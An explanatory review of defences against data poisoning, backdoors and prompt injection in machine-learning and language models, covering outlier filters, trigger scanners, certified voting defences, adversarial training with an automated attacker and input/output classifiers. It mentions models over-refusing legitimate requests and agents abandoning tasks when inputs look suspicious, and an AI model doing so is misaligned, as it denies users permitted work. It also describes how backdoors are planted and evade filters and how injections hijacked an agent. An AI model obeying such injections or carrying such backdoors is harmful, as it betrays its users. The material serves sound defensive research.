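Developers can also limit the influence of examples that differ greatly from the rest. This is easy when each example is a single number. Suppose 99 emails have lengths of 51, 52, 53 and so on up to 149 words. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 100. If an attacker adds two emails of 10,000 words, the mean rises to 296, while the median rises only to 101. Deleting the two long emails would also solve the problem.

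*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studied how well removing outliers protects a linear classifier. The defense removed examples that were too far from the average of their class, called the centroid. On images of handwritten 1s and 7s, and on images of dogs and fish, none of the paper's attacks raised the error above 4%, even when the attacker added poison equal to 30% of the clean data. But on film reviews, only 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23%.

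Film reviews have many features, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film. This gives attackers more room to construct harmful examples that stay close to the centroid. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) also found that positive and negative reviews are less well separated than the classes in more robust datasets.

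In these tests, Steinhardt and colleagues calculated the centroids from clean data. This gave the defender an unrealistic advantage, because a real developer has only a mixture of clean and poisoned data. Using the mixture instead made little difference for the images when up to 5% of the data was poisoned, but at 30% an attacker could distort the centroids and raise the error on handwritten digits to 40%.

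In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) later designed three attacks to evade a broad range of such filters. The attacks significantly increased errors in classifying both film reviews and spam. Koh and colleagues concluded that simple filters fail and that researchers should test better ones against attacks designed to evade them.

### Why distance misleads in many dimensions

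Suppose each email has 10,000 features, and in genuine mail each feature varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. By Pythagoras' theorem, a typical genuine email is about $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$ from the centre. An attacker can add emails in which every feature equals 1. These are also 100 from the centre, and none of their features is unusual, so a filter that checks distances or single features will keep them. If they make up 1% of the collection, they shift the mean of every feature by 0.01, which moves the overall mean by $0.01\times 100=1$.

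Using the median of each feature doesn't help here, because each median shifts by about 0.013, for a total error of about 1.3. In *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016) explain that several natural methods can have errors proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate and $d$ is the number of features.

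Their own method looks for directions in which the data vary too much. The malicious emails in the example all lie in the same direction from the centre. Along that direction they are 100 away, while genuine emails have a standard deviation of only 1. In general, if a small share $\varepsilon$ of the examples shifts the mean by $\Delta$, those examples must lie about $\Delta/\varepsilon$ away on average, which adds roughly

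$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2=\frac{\Delta^2}{\varepsilon}$$

to the variance in that direction. In the example this is $1/0.01=100$, compared with a normal variance of 1. An attacker who wanted to add no more than 0.1 to the variance could shift the mean by only $\sqrt{0.01\times 0.1}$, or about 0.03, however many features there were.

The filtering algorithm works as follows:

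1. Calculate the mean, and find the direction in which the examples vary most. Standard linear algebra finds it without trying every direction.
2. If the variance in that direction is about what clean data would have, stop and use the mean.
3. Otherwise, discard examples that lie implausibly far out along that direction.
4. Return to step 1.

In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) tested the filter on artificial data that was 10% poison and had 100 to 400 features. The errors of most simpler methods grew with the number of features, while the filter did almost as well as if all the poison had been removed. The researchers first had to tune the filter's thresholds, because a straightforward version often removed no outliers.

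The filter can also discard genuine data. When the researchers added noise to genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans, the filter removed most of the noise, but also the data of some real people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset had only four people from Turkey, so they looked like outliers. Filtering a language model's training data might remove text in a rare dialect for the same reason.

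### From averages to trained models

Developers usually want to train a good model rather than estimate an average, so *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies the filter to gradients. An example's gradient measures how the example would change the model's parameters, and malicious examples can do serious damage only if their gradients are large and point in a common direction. Sever trains a model, calculates every example's gradient, discards the examples whose gradients stand out along the direction of greatest variance, and repeats until none do.

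When 1% of a spam dataset was poisoned, Sever kept the error to 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other methods and 3% without poison. The tests included attacks that Koh and colleagues designed to evade simple filters. Discarding the examples that the model gets most wrong is less effective, because a model that has learned from the poison may fit the poison better than the genuine data. Sever retrains the model several times, which takes little compute for a spam filter but would take an enormous amount for a large language model.

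In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Mądry used the same idea to look for backdoors in neural networks. They found that a backdoor tends to make poisoned training images stand out in the network's internal representations, along the direction of greatest variance, although the pictures themselves may not look like outliers. On CIFAR-10, as few as 250 poisoned images could plant a backdoor that worked on more than 90% of test images with the trigger.

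A more careful attacker can avoid leaving this trace. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. In the test, the defender knew which class contained the poison. That class had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the defender could flag 135. For most pairs of classes, the defender found no poisoned images, although flagging 135 at random would have found about 17. The network's representations of poisoned and genuine images were too similar to separate.

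### Further training on clean data

Developers need to audit the trained model as well as filter its data, because Draganov and colleagues found poison that survived all 11 data-level defences they tested. Developers who suspect poison can also train the model further on clean data, with mixed results. Such training removed most of the company preferences that Graf and colleagues planted, but Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor often survived it.

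Graf and colleagues also tested poison without question-and-answer labels, which is harder to filter out. At a poison rate of 0.1%, it shifted the largest model's preferences by 18.2 percentage points before instruction tuning and by almost nothing afterwards. Instruction tuning can therefore counter poison that is hard to filter out of the data.

Backdoors are often harder to remove. AI News notes that they frequently survive safety training, so developers can't assume that a safety-trained model is free of them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without anyone needing to know the trigger. This method disturbs a model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway.

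### Searching for triggers

Random guessing has almost no chance of finding an exact three-word trigger, but the odds improve greatly if similar phrases also work. Suppose the words come from a list of 10,000, and any two of the three activate the backdoor if they are in the right places. About 30,000 phrases would then work, so a million random guesses would have a 3% chance of finding one.

Backdoors differ in how exact the trigger has to be. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also set off several backdoors. But Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models behaved normally when given a similar-looking phrase, and an attacker can train a model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger.

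A search can also use clues from the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for models whose weights are available. The user doesn't need to know anything about the backdoor beforehand. As The Hacker News (2026) explains, the scanner first extracts text that the model has memorised, which may include poisoned examples. It then picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by whether they cause the model's outputs and attention (how strongly each token draws on the others) to show patterns typical of a backdoor.

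According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For a backdoor that made models write insecure code, it found a working trigger in most of the six models tested. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish that the false-alarm rate is low, because a scanner with a 20% rate would still raise no false alarms in about one of every 18 tests of that size.

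The scanner works best on backdoors triggered by fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a backdoor triggered by a topic, an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 short texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

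Another method looks for triggers in a model's weights, without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) calculated a statistic from the weights that correctly identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It failed in all 16 cases where the attacker knew the method, and evading it did not make the backdoor less effective. However, this evasion required control over how the model was trained, so someone who can only add text to a training set could not do it. The weakness therefore matters more for models downloaded from strangers.

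Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) also concerns attackers with access to the weights. The researchers created a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons and found that leading AI agents could spot the edits. This result doesn't show that agents could find a backdoor learned from data, which may be spread over many more weights.

### Behavioural audits

Some poison changes a model's behaviour without any trigger. An auditor can look for it by asking the model many questions and comparing its answers with those of a clean model. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, a poison rate of 0.001% raised the largest model's preference for the attacker's company by about 11 percentage points before instruction tuning. By a standard statistical calculation, an auditor would need to ask each model about 300 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting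 this difference. Instruction tuning reduced the difference to 2.3 points, which would take over 7,000 questions per model to detect.

An auditor can easily ask a model thousands of questions, but has to choose the right subject. For example, an auditor would have no reason to test for a preference between Boeing and Airbus unless something suggested one. Developers also rarely have a clean but otherwise identical model to compare against, though an earlier version may be a reasonable substitute.

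A behavioural audit will miss a backdoor if none of its questions contains the trigger. Developers could instead monitor the model's internal activity while people use it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple classifiers detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave. The classifiers ranked such cases above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time, and some were trained only on general examples that did not include the trigger. Backdoors that a model picks up from poisoned web text might be harder to detect.

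### Repairing a poisoned model

Detecting a backdoor doesn't necessarily show how to remove it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features responded reliably to the trigger, but turning them off rarely stopped the switch. Turning off certain features elsewhere in the network did suppress it, so a repair has to target the features that cause the behaviour.

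Microsoft's scanner does not repair models either, and AI News says that the main option for a company that finds a backdoor in a downloaded model is to discard it. A developer with good provenance records can instead trace the poison to its source, remove everything from that source, and retrain from a copy of the model saved before the poison went in. If the poison was in the pretraining data from the start, no such copy exists, and the developer has to retrain from scratch.

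## What resistance to malicious data can be proved?

For some classifiers, developers can prove that a particular answer will stay the same despite any small change to the input or any small number of malicious training examples. Unlike a test, such a proof also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. But it covers only small attacks, the protected models are usually less accurate, and no method yet gives a useful guarantee for the pretraining of a large language model.

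### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate proves that no attack within a stated limit can change an output, but not that the output is correct. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model gets right and has a certificate for. Certified accuracy can still mislead. If 60% of an office's mail is spam, a filter that marks every message as spam has a certified accuracy of 60% against any attack. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) makes the same point about classifiers that always give one answer, and recommends always reading certified accuracy together with ordinary accuracy.

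A successful attack puts an upper bound on a model's robustness, and a certificate puts a lower bound on it. If the best known attack cuts accuracy to 60% and the certified accuracy is 45%, the true robust accuracy is between the two. Some inputs may lack a certificate because the proof is weak, not because the model is. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* compared two classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs with almost the same accuracy, 81.6% and 81.1%. Under the same limit on the attack, their certified accuracies were 75.8% and 51.7%, mainly because the proof for the first was tighter.

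Two methods that work with ordinary neural networks choose an answer by vote. One takes votes from a model's answers on many noisy copies of an input, and the other takes them from many separately trained models. A limit on what the attacker can change also limits how many votes can change, so the attacker cannot change the answer if its lead is big enough.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing protects a classifier against altered inputs. Other researchers had already proposed it when Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest guarantee that the votes alone can support. Their procedure for one image works as follows:

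1. Make 100 copies of the image and add random noise to every colour value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The class that the network assigns most often is the candidate answer.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many the network assigns to that class.
3. From this count, calculate a cautious estimate $p$ of the true share, which will be too high at most once in a thousand times.
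4. If $p$ is above one half, return the class with the safe radius below. Otherwise, give no answer.

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. Since 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$. With noise of 0.5 and a 90% majority, the radius is $0.5\times 1.28=0.64$, so no change smaller than 0.64 can alter the majority's answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, which range from 0 to 1. A change of size 1 could move one value from 0 to 1, or shift a thousand values by 8/255 each.

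The guarantee holds because altering the image slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes from such a move. It turned out to be a linear one, whose majority after a change of size $d$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, the majority starts at 90%. A change of size 0.3 cannot reduce it below 75%, and reducing it to 50% requires a change of at least 0.64. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it works for networks of any size.

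The procedure needs so many copies because the estimate $p$ has to be cautious. If only 100 copies were used and 90 agreed, $p$ would be about 77.5% and the radius 0.38. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, the radius could not exceed about 3.8 times the noise level. Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a large collection with a thousand classes, took 110 seconds on a graphics processor. An answer without a certificate needs only about 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet photographs with this procedure takes more than 1,500 processor-hours.

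More noise gives a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. For each radius, the table shows the noise level that worked best on ImageNet in 2019.

| Radius | Noise | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Cohen and colleagues had to train their networks on noisy pictures. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) instead removed the noise from each copy with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, and passed the result to an ordinary classifier. This required no further training and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71%, 14 points above the previous best.

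Later gains are harder to judge. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier on the diffusion model's worst mistakes and reached 74%, one of the highest figures so far, with a standard accuracy of 79%. They tested only 100 photographs, so the margin of error is almost nine points either way, and 74% is not clearly better than the earlier method's 71%. The improvement looks more convincing at larger radii, such as 3.0, where their method certified 29% of photographs and the earlier one 22%.

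*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) speeds up certification by replacing the noisy copies with a formula that treats the network as nearly linear around each image. This cut the time per ImageNet photograph from about 124 seconds to 11. There is reason to doubt the paper's claim that the result is a formal guarantee. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, real noisy copies certified 0.8% of photographs at radius 0.5, while the formula certified 81.1%. The formula is meant to approximate the votes of those copies, so such a large gap suggests that the approximation is poor.

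### Voting over parts of the training data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, used a vote to protect against poisoned training data. With 250 models, their method works like this:

1. Calculate a number from the contents of each training example, and use it to assign the example to one of 250 parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Show each new input to all 250 models and return the most common answer.

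An example's contents alone determine which part it goes in, so adding or removing one example changes only one part and therefore only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. A lead of $2k+1$ votes therefore withstands $k$ added or removed examples.

Suppose 160 models call a photograph a dog, 70 call it a cat and 20 give other answers, so "dog" leads by 90 votes. After 44 changes, "dog" would still win by at least 116 to 114, but a 45th could produce a tie, so the certificate covers 44 changes. Editing an example counts as two changes, because the old version is removed from one part and the new version may be added to another, so the certificate covers only 22 edits.

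The developer can use this certificate without having clean data. If the training set already contains up to 44 malicious additions, the vote of 160 to 70 proves that the models would have given the same answer without them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee extends to backdoors, as long as the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data.

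The method lowers accuracy because each model learns from so little data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, so each of 250 models gets about 200. The table shows how the number of models affects accuracy, and how many changes the system withstands while still giving a correct, certified answer on half the test photographs.

| Models | Accuracy | Changes withstood | Accuracy, labels-only version | Label changes withstood |
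|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | none | 89.0% | 392 |

The last two columns assume that the attacker can change labels but not photographs. Every model can then learn from all the photographs without their labels, and use its own part of the data only to learn the names of the classes. This makes a large difference, and suggests that a developer who trusts the photographs but not the people labelling them can get a useful guarantee with little sacrifice. The general method also does well on easy tasks. With 1,200 models, it classified 95.9% of handwritten digits correctly and withstood 448 changes.

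More sophisticated voting may not improve much on this. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtained stronger certificates by training several models on each example. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task takes $n$ clean examples to learn, no method can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned ones in a training set of $N$. If this is true, voting among models trained on parts of the data is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the models need as few examples as possible to learn the task.

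### Could a vote protect pretraining?

Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor in language models with 250 documents. To certify an answer against 250 added documents, a developer would need a lead of $2\times 250+1=501$ votes. That would take 501 models if they all agreed, or 1,253 if 70% usually voted for the leading answer and 30% for the runner-up.

The largest model in that study had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting the same data among 501 models would give each about 520 million tokens, enough for a model with 26 million parameters by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Such a model is far too weak to run a useful chatbot, and a vote among 501 of them would not be much better. Training them all would take less compute than training the large model, since each would be small and trained only on its own part of the data, but every answer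 would require running all of them.

Larger training sets would help. If the number of documents an attacker needs doesn't grow with the training set, the developer can keep the same number of parts and make each one larger. With 15 trillion tokens, each of 501 models could have about 1.5 billion parameters, though that is still a poor substitute for one large model trained on all the data.

The certificate is also very pessimistic, because it assumes that a single document can corrupt a model. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, even 100 documents were not enough. Suppose a developer trained ten models on separate parts of the data, and each took more than 100 documents to corrupt. An attacker with 250 documents could corrupt at most two models, even knowing how the data was split, and the other eight would outvote them. The certificate for ten models covers at most four changes.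 This estimate extrapolates from one simple backdoor, and a better-designed one might need fewer documents, but a vote among a few models could plausibly stop many attacks that it can't provably stop.

### Certificates for generated text

A classifier gives one answer, but a language model writes many tokens, each of which depends on the ones before. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the voting method to text and distinguishes two guarantees. Stability means that poisoning within the limit can't change any token of the output. Validity means that it can't make the model produce a particular harmful output. For example, poison that changes "Hello" to "Hi" breaks stability but does no harm, while validity would rule out poison that makes the model send an invoice to a stranger.

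Validity is often much easier to certify. Suppose 250 of 500 models begin a reply with "Hello", 240 with "Hi" and 10 with the first word of a scam. An attacker can tie "Hi" with "Hello" by corrupting five models. To tie the scam with the leading greeting, the attacker must take votes from both greetings, which requires corrupting at least 157 models.

Ghitu and Wicker tested validity on an agent that chooses among 150 tools. They split 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each part. For the typical request, an attacker would have to add or remove at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. This is nearly the highest guarantee possible with 500 models, so the models must have been close to unanimous on at least half the requests.

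The agent picked the right tool only 67% of the time, up from 40% without fine-tuning, and certificates apply equally to right and wrong choices. The guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could affect every vote.

For longer text, the guarantees covered only short stretches. With 20 models fine-tuned on people's preferences between answers, the part of a reply certified as stable averaged about six tokens against one changed example and half a token or less against nine. Validity was guaranteed for longer, about 20 to 25 tokens against one changed example and eight or nine tokens against nine.

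Ghitu and Wicker also measured how well voting stops an actual attack. They poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that a trigger would make the model bring up a subject such as Tesla or immigration. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against a vote of 20. In another case, the rate fell from 40.5% to 2.9%. The vote did better in all 24 comparisons, although the attack used far more poison than a vote of 20 can be certified to resist. Part of the improvement may be due to shorter training, since each of the 20 models trained for a twentieth as many steps as the single model and so may have learned less of everything, including the backdoor.

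Running 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor raised the time per request from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. With enough processors, the models could run at once and answer in 0.3 seconds, but the office would have to pay to run all 500 each time it chose a tool. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each copy made the system about six times faster, because the copies could share the rest of the computation, but it also cut accuracy to 54% and the typical certificate to 163 changes.

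### Proofs about a single model

Some researchers want guarantees for ordinary training that don't require hundreds of models. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) follows the training run step by step and calculates the range of values that each parameter could reach under any permitted poisoning. If every model within those ranges gives the same answer to an input, no permitted poisoning can change that answer. The ranges must be overestimated to be valid, so they can grow too wide to prove anything.

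*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by writing the attack, the whole training run and the final test as one optimisation problem. The solution is the worst possible attack, which also gives an exact guarantee. The method worked for linear models with 80 to 320 training examples, where the methods based on ranges could guarantee only 0% accuracy. On one set of 100 examples, the solver could identify the worst attack within an hour only if the attacker changed at most five labels. The approach is far from feasible for language models.

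### Distance and meaning

Certificates need a limit that mathematicians can work with, and it may have little to do with what attackers do. An ImageNet photograph, at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, has about 150,000 colour values. Brightening all of them by the smallest possible step, 1/255, is a change of size

$$\frac{\sqrt{150{,}528}}{255}\approx 1.5$$

Brightening a picture slightly can change it by three times the radius in the headline results, though nobody would notice the difference. The classifier may well still label the brighter picture correctly, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. Cropping the picture, as the pirates described by Gilmer and colleagues do, changes it far more. Distance is even less informative for an email, because changing one digit of an account number can matter more than rewriting the whole message.

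Certificates for training data have a similar weakness. They measure an attack by the number of examples, but a real attacker is limited by access, time or money. A guarantee against 44 added examples offers a lot of protection if each has to come from a different paying customer, but very little if a bot can post a thousand comments overnight.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Some backdoors are provably impossible to find with realistic amounts of computing power. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows how a malicious trainer could plant one. The simplest method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a hidden check so that the classifier gives the attacker's answer whenever the input contains a valid signature. A customer who can only submit inputs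 would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor.

A customer with access to the weights might notice the check, so Goldwasser and colleagues designed another backdoor for certain simple kinds of model. In this one, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Even someone who has the weights and the training data can't distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, unless they can solve a problem that cryptographers assume is intractable.

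This attacker has much more power than one who only supplies data. Someone who posts poisoned web pages can't add a signature check to the model or choose the developer's random numbers, so the proof doesn't show that data poisoning can create undetectable backdoors. The proof matters mainly to companies that download models or pay others to train them, because inspecting a model can't fully replace trusting whoever trained it.

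A defender may still be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Voting over parts of the data does this for poisoning, but only if the defender controls the training. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser and other colleagues proposed a way to clean up a finished model from an untrusted trainer, which works if the correct answers follow a known mathematical pattern. Suppose the correct answer $h(x)$ is a linear function with no constant term, so that for any $r$

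$$h(x)=h(x+r)-h(r)$$

If the correct answer is a linear function of the input, a user can get the answer for $x$ without giving the model $x$ itself. They pick a random $r$, query the model on $x+r$ and on $r$, and subtract the second answer from the first. If $r$ is random enough, each query on its own looks random, which hides any trigger in $x$. If the model errs on 1% of random inputs, each result is wrong at most 2% of the time, and taking the most common result over many choices of $r$ makes an error very unlikely. The method works against any backdoor, as long as the model is usually right on random inputs. But nobody knows of a comparable pattern in what makes an email spam or a reply helpful, so the method does not yet work for spam filters or chatbots.

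## How are language models and agents defended against malicious inputs?

No proof yet covers everything a chatbot or agent might read, so developers rely mostly on defences that they have to test by experiment. They train models to ignore instructions from the wrong source, run separate classifiers over what a model reads and writes, and limit what an agent can do if an attack fools it. The training improved a great deal in 2026, and classifiers came to need much less computation. But only limits outside the model can rule out a particular harm whatever the model outputs.

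### Ranking the sources of instructions

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. The developer's instructions come first and the user's second. Text from tools, such as emails and web pages, comes last and has no authority of its own. If the developer has told an office's AI assistant to write formally and an employee asks for bullet points, the assistant should write formal bullet points. If the employee asks for a summary of an email that contains an order to forward invoices, the assistant should summarize the email without forwarding the invoices.

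To teach this, the researchers generated conversations in which a lower-ranked text contains a conflicting order, and trained the model to answer as if the order were not there. They also included lower-ranked requests that the model should follow, because a model trained only on conflicts might learn to ignore its users.

The ranking doesn't settle every case. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to work through a to-do list that a colleague has emailed. The request gives the email some of the employee's authority, but probably not enough to justify an item such as "send last month's invoices to this address", so the assistant has to infer what the employee meant to allow.

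### Training against a generated attacker

People can't write enough attacks to train a large model, so OpenAI trains another model to write them. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. A scenario fixes which text the attacker controls, such as the body of an email, and what counts as a successful attack.
2. The attacking model, GPT-Red, writes an injection, observes how a defending model responds, and tries again.
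3. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one if it resists and still completes the user's task.
4. Both models learn from the result. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger or different attacks to earn anything.

OpenAI then used the finished attacker, GPT-Red, to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. Training GPT-Red took about as much computation as some of the company's largest training runs after pretraining. GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from the Gray Swan competition, compared with 13% for human attackers. It also practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real one and got its agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

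The table shows how often OpenAI's models followed GPT-Red's injections. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), and those for GPT-6 Astra are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers the models that ChatGPT's paying and free users received in October.

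| Model | Direct attacks that worked | Indirect attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.21% | 4.20% |

Direct attacks now rarely succeed in this test, but indirect attacks still work on the cheaper models. They succeeded about 14 times as often against GPT-6 Sol as against Astra. Most ChatGPT users get a model that is less robust than OpenAI's best.

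The models had trained against GPT-Red, so these figures may flatter them. Gray Swan's benchmark offers an outside check. With 15 attempts per scenario, its attacks had an 8.5% chance of succeeding against Astra, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had worked 0.21% of the time, as in OpenAI's own test, the chance of success within 15 attempts could have been at most

$$1-(1-0.0021)^{15}\approx 3.1\%$$

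Gray Swan's attacks must therefore have worked more often per attempt than GPT-Red's. The scenarios differ too, but a model is probably most resistant to the attacker it trained with.

Similar training seems to help against jailbreaks. On a fixed set of jailbreaks asking for high-risk biological information, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and Astra 97.3%. The comparison exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI had the attackers design these prompts to break its earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that played no part in Astra's training.

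Apart from the computation, the main drawback to look for is excessive caution. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for this and found no loss of general ability and no tendency to refuse legitimate requests. The October models are slightly more concerning. OpenAI acknowledges that some of Luna's good scores on jailbreaks may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. According to a Chinese news report by 鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, OpenAI also found that its models sometimes mistook an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection.

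### Why variety matters more than volume

A larger collection of attacks is not necessarily better training material. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on a study by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden who tested two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and produced 4,282.

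The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither was trained on. Under the most effective attack, the copy trained on 7,132 attacks followed the attacker's instructions in 47.5% of 40 tasks, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on 4,282.

Those percentages represent 19 and 11 tasks. If the two copies were equally robust, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in fifteen comparisons. The researchers picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so neither figure is a typical failure rate. The larger collection did worse in three of the study's four set-ups, which makes the result more believable.

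The researchers think this is partly because each attack tool keeps repeating itself. For example, an injection might work by claiming that the user's request has already been dealt with, and the tool then makes the same claim in many other tasks. Both tools reward variety but measure it by wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* had already observed that automated attack tools tend either to repeat known strategies or to come up with new ones that don't work.

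Generating more attacks can't make up for this. If a tool uses a certain trick in one attack out of 100,000, a collection of 7,132 attacks has only a 7% chance of containing it, and the model may never learn to resist it. A tool that uses the trick once in a hundred attacks would almost certainly include it among the first 500.

The study's system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attack tool an extra reward for using a new one. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. This check matters because agents trained in the usual way can learn to give up whenever something looks suspicious, which stops both the attack and the user's task.

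On AgentDojo, a public set of everyday tasks for agents, standard injections worked less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models trained with PIPETTE. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. The training did not reduce performance when there was no attack. Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, up from 61.86%, a difference of only three tasks.

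### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A developer can also leave the main model as it is and have another model check its inputs and outputs. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, published in January 2025, do this for jailbreaks, mainly those aimed at help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons:

1. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed and what is forbidden. Questions about household chemicals might be on one side and the production of nerve agents on the other.
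2. A language model generates many examples of both kinds, including translations and versions that imitate known jailbreaks.
3. Two classifiers train on the examples. One checks the user's input. The other checks the reply while the main model is writing it, and can stop it partway.

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts, of which 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic then challenged the public to get answers to eight forbidden questions, and within a week four people had each gotten answers to all eight.

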